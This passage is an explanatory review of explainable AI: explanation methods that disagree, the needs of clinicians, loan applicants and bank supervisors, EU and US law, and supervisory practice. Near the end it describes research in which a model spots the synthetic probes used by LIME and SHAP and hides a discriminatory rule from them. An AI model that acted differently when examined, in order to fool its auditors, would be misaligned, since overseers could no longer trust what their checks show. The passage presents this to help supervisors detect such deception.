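Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's most important inputs as debt, income and missed payments, and another ranks them as debt, account age and income. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires an input to have the same position in both lists. Only debt does, so rank agreement is 1/3.

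The researchers used such measures to compare six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

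Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. In the earlier example of the one-input model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², a person with x = 1 had a Shapley value of +2. A linear fit close to that point would have a slope of about zero, because the curve is flat at its peak. The Shapley value compares the model's output for this person with its average output, while the slope shows how a small change in x would affect the output. A developer who picks one method is choosing which of these questions to answer, perhaps without realising it.

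In other cases the method is at fault. A data scientist interviewed by Hong and colleagues found that LIME gave very different results depending on the random seed. SHAP was more consistent, but the data scientist did not think that was enough to make it good.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Testing the model directly on altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, doesn't depend on whether the methods agree.

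### Checking explanations of language models

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and academics about explaining models that process text (*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME, for tasks such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to vacancies. The interviewees wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand. Eleven said their current methods weren't good enough for their purposes. The researchers had approached 94 people, so those who took part may have had stronger views than most.

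Some of their difficulties came from gaps in knowledge. An explanation that made sense to a developer could be unclear to a client, and an engineer who sees which words in a medical record affected a prediction may not know enough medicine to judge whether those words justify it. Others complained that they had no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation and no human-written reference explanations to compare it with.

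The interviews ended in September 2024 and mostly concerned classifiers. SHAP and LIME need too much computing power to be practical for large language models, but these models can write their own explanations in seconds. This removes the delay that held back the insurer and makes checking the explanations the new bottleneck.

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, asked nine AI researchers and practitioners how they evaluate generated text. All nine said that automated judges, which score each output without human review, were becoming popular. The five who worked at large technology companies used them almost by default, because they could rarely wait for people to rate the text. Academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor's team typically collected ratings for a small sample and compared them with the automated scores.

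The interviewees had trouble making sense of the scores. One wanted the system to explain how it had arrived at them. Another trusted a score when it matched their own judgement, which is little help when that judgement is wrong. One said their team looked only at a sample of the explanations and found this unsatisfactory. Three of the nine had never evaluated explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as checking translations.

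Hossain and colleagues then built a tool for examining explanations that a model writes for its answers to questions about images. It displays three scores for each explanation: whether the image supports its claims, whether it mentions the relevant things in the image, and whether it favors the model's answer over the alternatives. In one example, the model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the correct answer was competitive. The explanation got full marks for mentioning the relevant things, because it mentioned both animals. But a second model judged that the explanation supported the right answer with a probability of 0.995 and the model's wrong answer with 0.915. The third score is the probability for the model's answer divided by the total:

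$$\frac{0.915}{0.995 + 0.915} \approx 0.48$$

The low score correctly signals that the explanation fits two incompatible answers, which the perfect score for mentioning the animals would have hidden.

Sixteen people, mostly PhD students, used this tool and a simpler, spreadsheet-like one for ten minutes each to search for problems. They flagged an average of 2.44 problems with the new tool and 1.69 with the simpler one (p = 0.04). The researchers didn't check whether the flagged problems were real. Participants opened only about six examples in ten minutes with the new tool. At that rate, one person would need more than 26 hours to review a thousand explanations.

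Better scores of this kind would still not show whether an explanation is faithful. The model in the study chose its answer first and then explained it. The scores compare the explanation with the image and the possible answers, so a convincing explanation could do well on all three even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose its answer.

### What doctors and teachers would do with an explanation

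Developers mostly want to find out what is wrong with a model, while professional users have to decide what to do about the person in front of them. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five computer-science teachers how they would act on the information an AI system gave them. Each participant thought aloud while looking at a mock screen. The doctors imagined using a system that recommends drug doses for a hospital patient who is also under the care of other doctors, and the teachers imagined one that helps place students in courses.

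The researchers identified 60 kinds of action. Some take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record or messaging a colleague. Others take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a student's parents. The rest are mental, such as comparing a recommendation with prior knowledge or thinking of alternative treatments. Mental actions were the most common, with 2,190 instances, compared with 270 outside the system and 200 within it.

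That total needs careful reading because the researchers counted changes in feeling and belief as actions. One doctor, for example, said they would trust the model more if they could see which variables it had used. More trust helps the patient only if the recommendation is right. Comparing the recommendation with a clinical guideline is more clearly useful, because it could expose a mistake.

Participants wanted 12 kinds of information, which the researchers grouped under four themes:

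| Theme | Information wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The details it used; what would have led to a different output | Linking a recommended drug to the patient's glucose level and age |
| How the system was made | Technical details and accuracy; its designers' assumptions; its data | Whether the data came from one hospital or the whole country |
| The surrounding work | Trusted references; the credentials of designers and users; colleagues' experiences; who else is involved | Whether a pain specialist or a junior doctor had rejected the recommendation |
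| Accountability | How to get help; consequences for the user; consequences for others | Getting an answer to a medical query within about 20 minutes |

Feature attributions and counterfactuals address only the first row. Participants mentioned trusted references, such as research papers, clinical guidelines and teaching standards, more often than any other kind of information. The mock screen included a search bar that linked to such sources, which may have prompted these answers. Still, a doctor who wants to know whether a dose is right has good reason to consult a guideline, because an attribution can only show how the model arrived at the dose.

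Doctors have more specific needs too, although the evidence comes from few people. Nine doctors took part in this study, which used an imagined situation. Hong and colleagues interviewed three people who worked in healthcare. Only one was a doctor, and the other two described what they had heard from doctors.

One need is to know where the model tends to fail. In the hospital project described earlier, a participant who asked which algorithm the system used really wanted to know what it was likely to miss. The doctor interviewed by Hong and colleagues worked on a model that predicts deaths, and cared less about its overall accuracy than about preventing catastrophic errors, such as failing to treat a critically ill patient. Overall accuracy also leaves the user uncertain about individual cases. One of the teachers asked of a system that was 95% accurate what would happen to the other 5%.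 To act on that figure, she would need some indication of which students were likely to be in the 5%.

Explanations also have to fit the way doctors work. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that doctors had named five things they always look at, and that a ranking of 200 inputs would be no use to them. Settling what the screen should show took several discussions. To judge whether a patient could afford to keep taking a drug, one of the doctors in the 2026 study wanted to see each drug's cost next to the recommendation, which no explanation of the model would supply.

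The same data scientist reported that doctors would rather know what they could change about a patient than why the model made its prediction. Explanation methods can easily mislead people who want this. Even if entering a lower blood pressure reduces the model's predicted risk, that doesn't show that lowering the patient's blood pressure would reduce the real risk. A chief scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that finding causal factors was the "holy grail" of explanation, and many organisations said they would use causal explanations if they could get them.

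Finally, doctors need to be able to overrule the model and have an alternative to its recommendation. One doctor thought the system should offer several options, in case the patient had already had side effects from the recommended drug. Others wanted to see which colleagues had rejected a recommendation and why. Everyone Hong and colleagues interviewed in healthcare and finance thought people could not reconsider a decision without knowing why the model made its prediction. That may be too strong, since a doctor who knows a patient is allergic to a drug can reject it without any explanation. Explanations matter more when the doctor has no such knowledge and must judge whether the model has detected something real.

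### Where the two groups' needs conflict

Developers and professional users work on different scales. An engineer may spend days on a fault that affects thousands of predictions, whereas a doctor may have a few minutes for a single prediction. This difference need not cause conflict, because a company can give each group its own tool, but it does when one group decides what the other sees.

Suppose a hospital's developers show doctors only the five inputs that doctors usually consider. The list is quick to read and fits their routine, but if the model has learned to rely on which ward ordered a test, the list leaves out what should make a doctor suspicious. Developers need to see such oddities to fix them, and doctors need to know when they affect a patient. A short list could meet both needs if it came with a warning whenever an input outside the list had a large effect.

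Their needs also conflict over trust, because developers often need colleagues to trust their models, while professional users need to know when a model shouldn't be trusted. If a developer chooses the explanation that wins the most acceptance, doctors may become less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

In lending, the conflict between developers and users is partly about money. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that the bank's representatives have a strong interest in granting more loans, so they look for explanations that show how to turn a refusal into an approval. This can help applicants, for instance when paying off a debt makes a loan affordable. But a representative could also use the explanation to find a change to the form that raises the applicant's score without making her more likely to repay. The model would then be less accurate, and the applicant could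 end up with a loan she cannot afford.

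## What people subject to decisions need

A refused loan applicant may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. To understand the refusal, she needs the true reason for it. To contest it, she needs evidence that the bank got something wrong, and to change the next decision, she needs a step she can take.

Suppose the bank's records show that the applicant owes £20,000, but she paid off £8,000 of that last month. An attribution of the refusal mainly to debt is accurate, because the model did respond to the recorded figure. But it doesn't help her find the mistake, since it would look the same if the record were correct. To find it, she needs to see the £20,000 figure, and ideally its source and date. Under a counterfactual calculated from the same record, she would need to reduce her debt by £8,000, which she has already done. If she relied on it, she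 might spend months paying off another £8,000 unnecessarily.

Someone may accept the figures used in a decision about her but object to the rule, for instance because it counts her postcode against her. She then needs to know which inputs the model uses. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop where 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed this kind of case. People usually have a view of what should matter in a decision about them, so an explanation that names the inputs gives them something to challenge.

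Or she might argue that the model missed something relevant, such as a better-paid job that starts next month. No explanation of the score can settle that. She needs someone at the bank who will listen and can override the model.

### Finding a step she can take

The nearest counterfactual can be useless as advice. Suppose the bank adds age to its model, and the new version would have approved the 52-year-old applicant if she had been 49. If age typically varies by 10 years among applicants, a three-year change has a distance of 0.3, compared with 1.5 for earning £15,000 more and 2 for owing £8,000 less. The search would therefore return the change in age, which she cannot make.

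The remedy is to search only among situations she could reach from where she is now. Her age cannot fall, her qualifications can only increase, and her income can rise only so far before she applies again. Some inputs also change together. If she changes jobs for a higher salary, her time with her current employer drops to zero, which could offset some of the benefit of the higher salary.

With age fixed, the search returns £15,000 more income. Suppose she can't raise her income by more than £5,000. If the model's approval boundary is a straight line, earning £15,000 more moves her as far towards approval as paying off £8,000 of debt. Earning £5,000 more would close a third of the gap, and paying off about £5,300 would close the rest. The distances for these two changes are 0.5 and 1.33, or 1.83 in total. The combination is therefore nearer than paying off £8,000 alone, and each change is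 smaller than it would have to be on its own.

The bank can set some of these limits itself, since no applicant can get younger. But it doesn't know whether this applicant could earn an extra £5,000, and a standard limit will be wrong for many people. Sometimes no change within the applicant's reach would reverse the decision. She should know that, because it spares her a pointless second application and may lead her to ask whether the bank should be using a rule that she can do nothing about.

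Leaving fixed attributes such as age and race out of explanations makes them more practical as advice, but it can also hide grounds for a complaint and make the model harder to challenge. "You would have got the loan at 49" doesn't help an applicant get a loan, but it could be her best evidence of age discrimination. When Wachter and colleagues let their search for explanations change race, it revealed that their model depended on race. A bank could run the search twice, excluding fixed attributes for advice and including them for anyone who wants to contest the decision.

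### Whether explanations help people game the system

A common objection to explaining decisions is that people will use the explanations to game the system. Suppose a bank's model gives higher scores to people who apply during office hours, because they repaid more often in the past. If applicants learn this, they will apply during office hours whether or not they are likely to repay. The bank will then lose a useful signal and may lose more money on bad loans.

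One reply is that the time of day was a poor ground for the decision. Applying at noon doesn't help anyone repay, and the bank would struggle to justify refusing a nurse because she filled in the form after a night shift. But paying off debt lowers a person's monthly repayments and probably makes them a safer borrower, so the bank has little to fear from applicants who follow that advice.

The reply works well for inputs that merely correlate with repayment, but an input can be a good ground for a decision and still be easy to fake. For example, applicants can lie about their income. The bank can deal with that by checking payslips, and hiding the fact that income matters would achieve very little.

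Fraud detection is a harder case. A pattern of payments may be a good sign of theft only while thieves don't know that the bank looks for it. If the bank has no better signal, it has a good reason not to tell a customer whose payment was blocked what triggered the alert. An innocent customer can still contest the block without knowing the pattern if she can prove to staff that she made the payment.

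How much an explanation reveals also depends on the model. An applicant who learns that either £15,000 more income or £8,000 less debt would have got her approved knows two points on the approval boundary. If the boundary is a straight line, she knows the whole rule. Two counterfactuals reveal much less about a model with hundreds of inputs, although a broker who collected thousands of them could learn a lot.

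Participants in the workshop described by Bhatt and colleagues considered a tool that screens applications to rent flats and explains its refusals. They predicted that brokers and well-informed applicants would adjust their next applications, while disadvantaged applicants would stay stuck in a cycle of rejection. One participant suggested using simpler models whose explanations people could act on. Withholding explanations might also leave disadvantaged applicants behind, because brokers see many decisions and could work out some of the rule even if the landlord explained nothing.

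### What European data-protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

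Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

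An Austrian court had found in 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court, where a court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer.

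The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. The main purpose of the explanation is to let them contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The judges suggested that in CK's case it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

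This standard covers the needs of affected people unevenly:

- The words "actually applied" require a true reason. A fluent rationale that left out what decided the case should fail, however well the customer understood it.
- Evidence of wrong data comes mainly from another part of Article 15, which lets people see the data a company holds about them.
- The court didn't require a feasible step. Telling CK that she would have passed if she were younger might satisfy the judges' suggestion, though it would only help her to contest the decision.

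Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that such a blanket exclusion breaks EU law. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. CK might never see the formula, but the authority or court could check whether Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was true.

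Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi also reported that a draft compromise between member states drops this change. In mid-August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering the package and that further negotiations were likely.

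### The AI Act and American credit notices

The GDPR right is weaker when a human takes part in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess credit. The right applies when a decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law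 already provides this right.

It is uncertain whether she can use this right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had come into force and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. It did not change Article 86, so that article's application date is still 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk won't apply until 2 December 2027, and a bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

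The postponement may have effects beyond the new date, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps its current scoring model could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on what these explanations must contain. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that they should enable people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it, and that companies should offer them without waiting for a request. BEUC wants explanations to help people discover, for example, that a system used biased data or lacked proper human oversight. The "main elements of the decision" may not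 reveal such problems, since an applicant who sees only her own case has little chance of detecting biased training data, even with a good explanation.

American law takes a narrower approach, which applies to credit decisions whether or not a model made them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that her score was too low. But the official commentary on the regulation allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. A notice could list only "length of residence", which doesn't tell her what she could do to improve her chances. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law requires it to tell her which agency supplied the report and that she can get a free copy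 and dispute mistakes. This helps her find errors in the report, but not in the lender's model.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. One change affects how an applicant can use the reasons for a refusal, although notices of refusal are not among the three subjects of the amendment listed in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, or harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. An applicant who learns that the lender counted her postcode, and can show that this disadvantages black applicants, has therefore lost one way of contesting the refusal.

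### What developers write when told to explain

Even a clear legal duty to explain depends on someone being able to write a useful explanation. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether 194 graduate students on a course about building machine-learning systems could do so. Most had some experience as data scientists or software engineers, and 29% had worked in industry. After lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, each spent about eight hours writing explanations for an imaginary device that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness.

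The first experiment had 124 participants and tested whether the wording of a policy mattered. Some received one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* calling for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. Others also received a detailed list of requirements. The researchers also varied the policy's stated purpose. Some participants read that it was meant to help people work with AI, some that it was meant to preserve people's dignity, and the rest were given no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which didn't affect their grades.

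Neither the length of the policy nor its purpose made much difference. Participants mostly explained what they already knew how to explain. Of the explanations of individual results, 98% highlighted parts of the eye image, often with no description of what the highlights meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

In the second experiment, another 70 students received the detailed list and were told to write a handbook for nurses and a handout for patients. This time their grades depended on compliance. They met more of the requirements, but only 20% reported which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy asked for language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, but across both experiments only four explanations of individual results passed an automated test for that reading level.

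The quality of the explanations hardly improved. The researchers judged that 88% of them would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning, and that 22% of those for patients relied on unexplained medical terms. About two-thirds ignored how people would use the device, for example by omitting what a patient should do next. This was the only failing that became significantly less common in the second experiment, perhaps because the graded list required participants to cover harms and how to report them. The second group also knew in advance who its readers would be, so grading may not fully explain the improvement.

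No patients or nurses read the explanations, so the failure rates depend on the researchers' judgement. The researchers had interviewed patients and clinicians beforehand, but acknowledge that they may have judged the explanations more harshly than ordinary readers would. The students also had no contact with users, whereas a company could test a draft on patients. The study shows that a written policy is not enough for developers like these, even when somebody enforces it, but it doesn't show whether better training or user testing would work.

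One of the better handouts told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and urged her to see an eye specialist. Even the best handouts contained more than the clinicians would have wanted. Based on clinical practice, a handout would include the result, the personal data used, the next step and a contact for questions or doubts. Such a handout would help a patient act on the result or question it, but would explain almost nothing about how the model reached it.

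### What affected people say they want

Very little evidence comes directly from people subject to decisions made with deployed models. The workshop on external stakeholders, like most of the interviews described earlier, relied on professionals. CK spent years in court trying to find out how an agency had scored her. Her case shows how much an explanation can matter to someone, but it is unusual, because most people who are refused a phone contract don't sue.

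Drawing on earlier design studies and their own research, Nahar and colleagues report that users tend not to want detailed technical explanations because they assume they wouldn't understand them. They care more about whether a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an independent party has audited it. This is only what users ask for, and they might ask for a counterfactual explanation if they had seen a clear one. But even someone who fully understands the explanation she receives has reason to want an audit, because she cannot check whether the explanation is true or whether the model treats other people fairly.

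## What oversight bodies need

An oversight body has to judge a whole system and the organisation that runs it, so even a perfect explanation of one decision is of little use to it. A bank's supervisor, for example, can compare thousands of decisions, ask how the bank tested its model and find out who should have noticed when it went wrong. An applicant refused by the bank sees only her own decision, and her right to an explanation covers only that one.

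A supervisor also has more reason than most recipients to be suspicious of an explanation. The bank usually supplies it and might gain from making it flattering, because the supervisor can restrict the model or penalise the bank. An engineer looking for a fault gains nothing from a flattering explanation.

### What Dutch banks and supervisors said

*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) compares what supervisors want to know with what banks think supervisors want to know. The researchers held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One of the four researchers worked at the Dutch central bank, which supervises banks. The interviews covered consumer credit, the detection of money laundering, and credit risk, where models predict defaults and help determine how much capital a bank must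 hold.

The researchers listed ten types of information that an explanation could draw on. They asked supervisors which ones mattered for their work, and asked banks which ones they thought mattered to supervisors. For all three uses, the supervisors said that all ten did. The contrast was widest for money laundering:

| Type of information | Supervisors | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a particular outcome | Yes | No | Yes |
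| Data and features behind a particular outcome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data used to train and test the system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Performance and accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principles, rules and guidelines for the design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process of design, development and testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the bank handles feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the bank trains the people who explain the system | Yes | No | Yes |
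| Who designed, developed and implemented the system | Yes | No | Partly |
| Who is accountable for the system | Yes | No | Yes |

For consumer credit, one bank chose all ten types and another chose six. Only one bank answered for credit risk, and it chose the same six, so it may be the second bank. The banks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the supervisors.

Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors want an explanation of the whole system, while banks tend to think that only the model needs explaining. Most interviewees, especially the technical ones, associated explainability with tools like SHAP, which fits this conclusion, but the banks' choices don't fit it well. Bank A left out explanations of the model, namely the reasons for individual outcomes and the data behind them. Like every other bank, it included the design rules and the testing process. The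 table better supports the narrower finding that some banks underestimate how much supervisors want explained.

Kuiper and colleagues warn that the gap may be smaller than it looks. Bank staff may have understood the law differently from supervisors. Laws are also hard to translate into exact requirements for a new technology, which may lead people to assume very broad ones. The sample was small and came from one country. Nobody asked the supervisors to rank the ten types, so they could easily call everything relevant. The study records what they asked for, but it doesn't show which information they would need to catch a bad model.

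Dutch consumer lending standards limit how much a bank may lend to someone in a given financial position, whatever its model recommends. One supervisor relied mainly on this limit to protect borrowers, which it could do without understanding the model. However, a model could still pick out loans within the limit that are profitable for the bank but bad for the borrower.

In credit risk, the rules effectively limited banks to simple models, mostly logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. A bank had to run a new model alongside its existing one for at least three years before it could get approval. The first bank to try a new method could expect approval to take at least another year and a half.

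For anti-money-laundering systems, the supervisor accepted any kind of model that a bank could explain to both the supervisor and its own staff. It had no fixed definition of a sufficient explanation and judged each case separately. If a bank could not explain its system, the supervisor took this as a sign that the bank was not managing its risks.

### Explaining the model and explaining the system

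Kuiper and colleagues propose separate terms for these two tasks. Model explainability is about how an input leads to an output, and attributions and counterfactuals contribute to it. System explainability is about the people, data and procedures around the model, such as how the bank designed the process and who is responsible for data quality.

The applicant described earlier had paid off £8,000, but her record still showed a debt of £20,000. An explanation of the model would correctly show that debt lowered her score. An explanation of the system might show that the bank updates its debt records only once a quarter and that nobody checks them when a customer objects. The supervisor would then know that the same fault could affect everyone who had recently repaid a loan.

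One of the Dutch banks used a model with about ten variables to mark mortgage applications with traffic-light colours for its staff. It deliberately told the staff little about how the model worked so that they couldn't game it. The model was simple enough to explain, but the staff could not have said why an application was red. A supervisor who looked only at the model would miss the staff's lack of understanding. Whether that matters depends on what the bank expects its staff to catch. If they are supposed to correct the model's mistakes, they probably need to know more.

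An explanation of the system can't replace an explanation of the model either. A bank could have clear procedures and a named person responsible for every step and still use a model that penalises applicants for their postcode.

### What American supervisors look for

American bank supervisors have long treated explanation as part of managing "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It divided model validation into three parts, and its replacement keeps them.

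Conceptual soundness means that the model's design makes sense. The bank has to justify its choice of inputs, data and assumptions, for example by showing that records of past borrowers are a reasonable guide to current applicants.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 5% of them should have defaulted. In lending, this check covers only approved borrowers, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

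Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Retraining a model can also change its explanation for the same case, as Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) point out in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*. The paper describes needs they encountered at the European Central Bank, which uses machine learning to check financial data. A lender that retrained its model might give debt as the main reason for refusing an applicant in March and income in June, although her figures were the same. If she complained, a supervisor would need to know which version of the model had scored her.

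Assessing conceptual soundness depends most on understanding how the model works. Outcomes analysis and monitoring can reveal that a model is failing even if nobody can explain why. All three need someone willing to act on the problems they find, so supervisors also look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

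### What is in force in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

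The new text mentions interpretability only once. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest that a bank could use interpretability measures or compare the model with others when assessing the theory behind it isn't practical. The withdrawal of older documents may matter more. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC cancelled a handbook for examiners and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook defined explainability as how well bank staff understand an AI system's decisions, and examiners using it were supposed to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk.

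The April guidance also excludes generative AI, such as large language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as making predictions. It therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads them. In November the OCC published a separate framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which mainly concerns these excluded systems. The title is a recent presidential order's term for artificial intelligence in general and doesn't imply that banks have superhuman systems.

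The OCC's framework focuses examiners on what a system is allowed to do. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors in classifying a system's risk, along with its autonomy and whether its decisions can be reversed. The framework creates no enforceable requirements. The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

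Insurance supervisors have been more explicit about explanation. In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises supervisors to require meaningful explanations of AI outcomes, especially those that significantly affect customers or an insurer's solvency. Supervisors could require an insurer to provide Shapley values or LIME explanations as a condition of using a complex model. If those tools aren't good enough for a high-risk use, the insurer should consider a simpler model. If it keeps a complex model that it can't adequately explain, it should consider other safeguards, such as human oversight.

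Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also accept less explainability in return for better predictions, if there are adequate safeguards. For models that calculate a bank's capital, one safeguard they suggest is an output floor. If a standard formula requires £100 million of capital and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least £70 million, even if its model calculates £40 million. Like the Dutch lending limit, a floor reduces the harm from errors that nobody can explain. It wouldn't help an applicant whom a model had wrongly refused, so it can't replace explanations in lending decisions.

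### Why supervisors can't rely on supplied explanations

A bank that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could build a model that misleads the explanation tool. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration. Both tools run a model on many artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such inputs, then built a model that followed a discriminatory rule for real people and a harmless one for artificial inputs. One version classified defendants purely by race, but the explanations mostly attributed its decisions to an irrelevant feature.

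A bank could give a misleading explanation without going that far. Explanation methods often disagree, so it could try several and submit the explanation that looks best. It could also record debt in two columns, which made income look like the main reason in the earlier loan example. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research concluding that this kind of ambiguity makes after-the-fact explanations ineffective when the parties have opposing interests.

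What a supervisor can check therefore depends on what it has access to:

| Access | What the supervisor can check | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations prepared by the bank | Whether the bank's account is coherent | The bank chose the method and the examples |
| The ability to run the model | Whether changing an input changes the decision | The bank may use a different model for real customers |
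| Records of past decisions | Whether the model it was given produced them | The records may be incomplete or altered |
| Code, training data and development records | How the bank built the model and what it tested | The model may be too complex to understand by reading it |

Being able to run the model is especially valuable. A supervisor could take real applications, change only the postcode to another plausible one, and count how many decisions change. The trick that Slack and colleagues demonstrated would probably fail here, because the altered applications would still look real. The supervisor also wouldn't need to trust any explanation method. However, the test can miss indirect discrimination if the model relies on something closely related to postcodes instead of the postcodes themselves.

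The supervisor also needs to know that it has the model that the bank really uses. It can rerun past applications and compare the results with the decisions that customers received. If the two models disagree on a share *p* of applications, the probability that *n* randomly chosen reruns reveal no disagreement is

$$P(\text{no disagreement found}) = (1-p)^n$$

If they disagree on 1% of applications, 300 reruns would miss this only about 5% of the time. If they disagree on 0.1%, perhaps because the bank treats one small neighbourhood differently, 300 reruns would miss it 74% of the time. The supervisor should therefore choose the sample itself and include more applications from groups it is concerned about. A language model can give different answers to the same application, so one mismatch proves nothing. The supervisor would have to run each application several times and compare how often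 the model approves it.

Banks can't always provide this access, because they buy many of their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. A supplier may refuse to reveal its code or data, and it has reasons to present its product favourably. Under the April guidance, American banks are still expected to understand a supplier's model and monitor its results. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes further and tells banks to treat a bought model as unfit for use if they don't fully understand it.

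Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding a formula from the public than from a supervisor. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling drew a similar distinction. But access is only useful to a supervisor whose staff can run tests and interpret the results, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues urge regulators to invest in training their staff.

### When several models act in sequence

These checks become harder when a decision comes from several models. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) review systems in which AI agents divide up a task, share a memory and use outside tools such as databases. They argue that most explanation methods are designed for a single model making a single prediction, so they poorly suit systems that plan and act over many steps.

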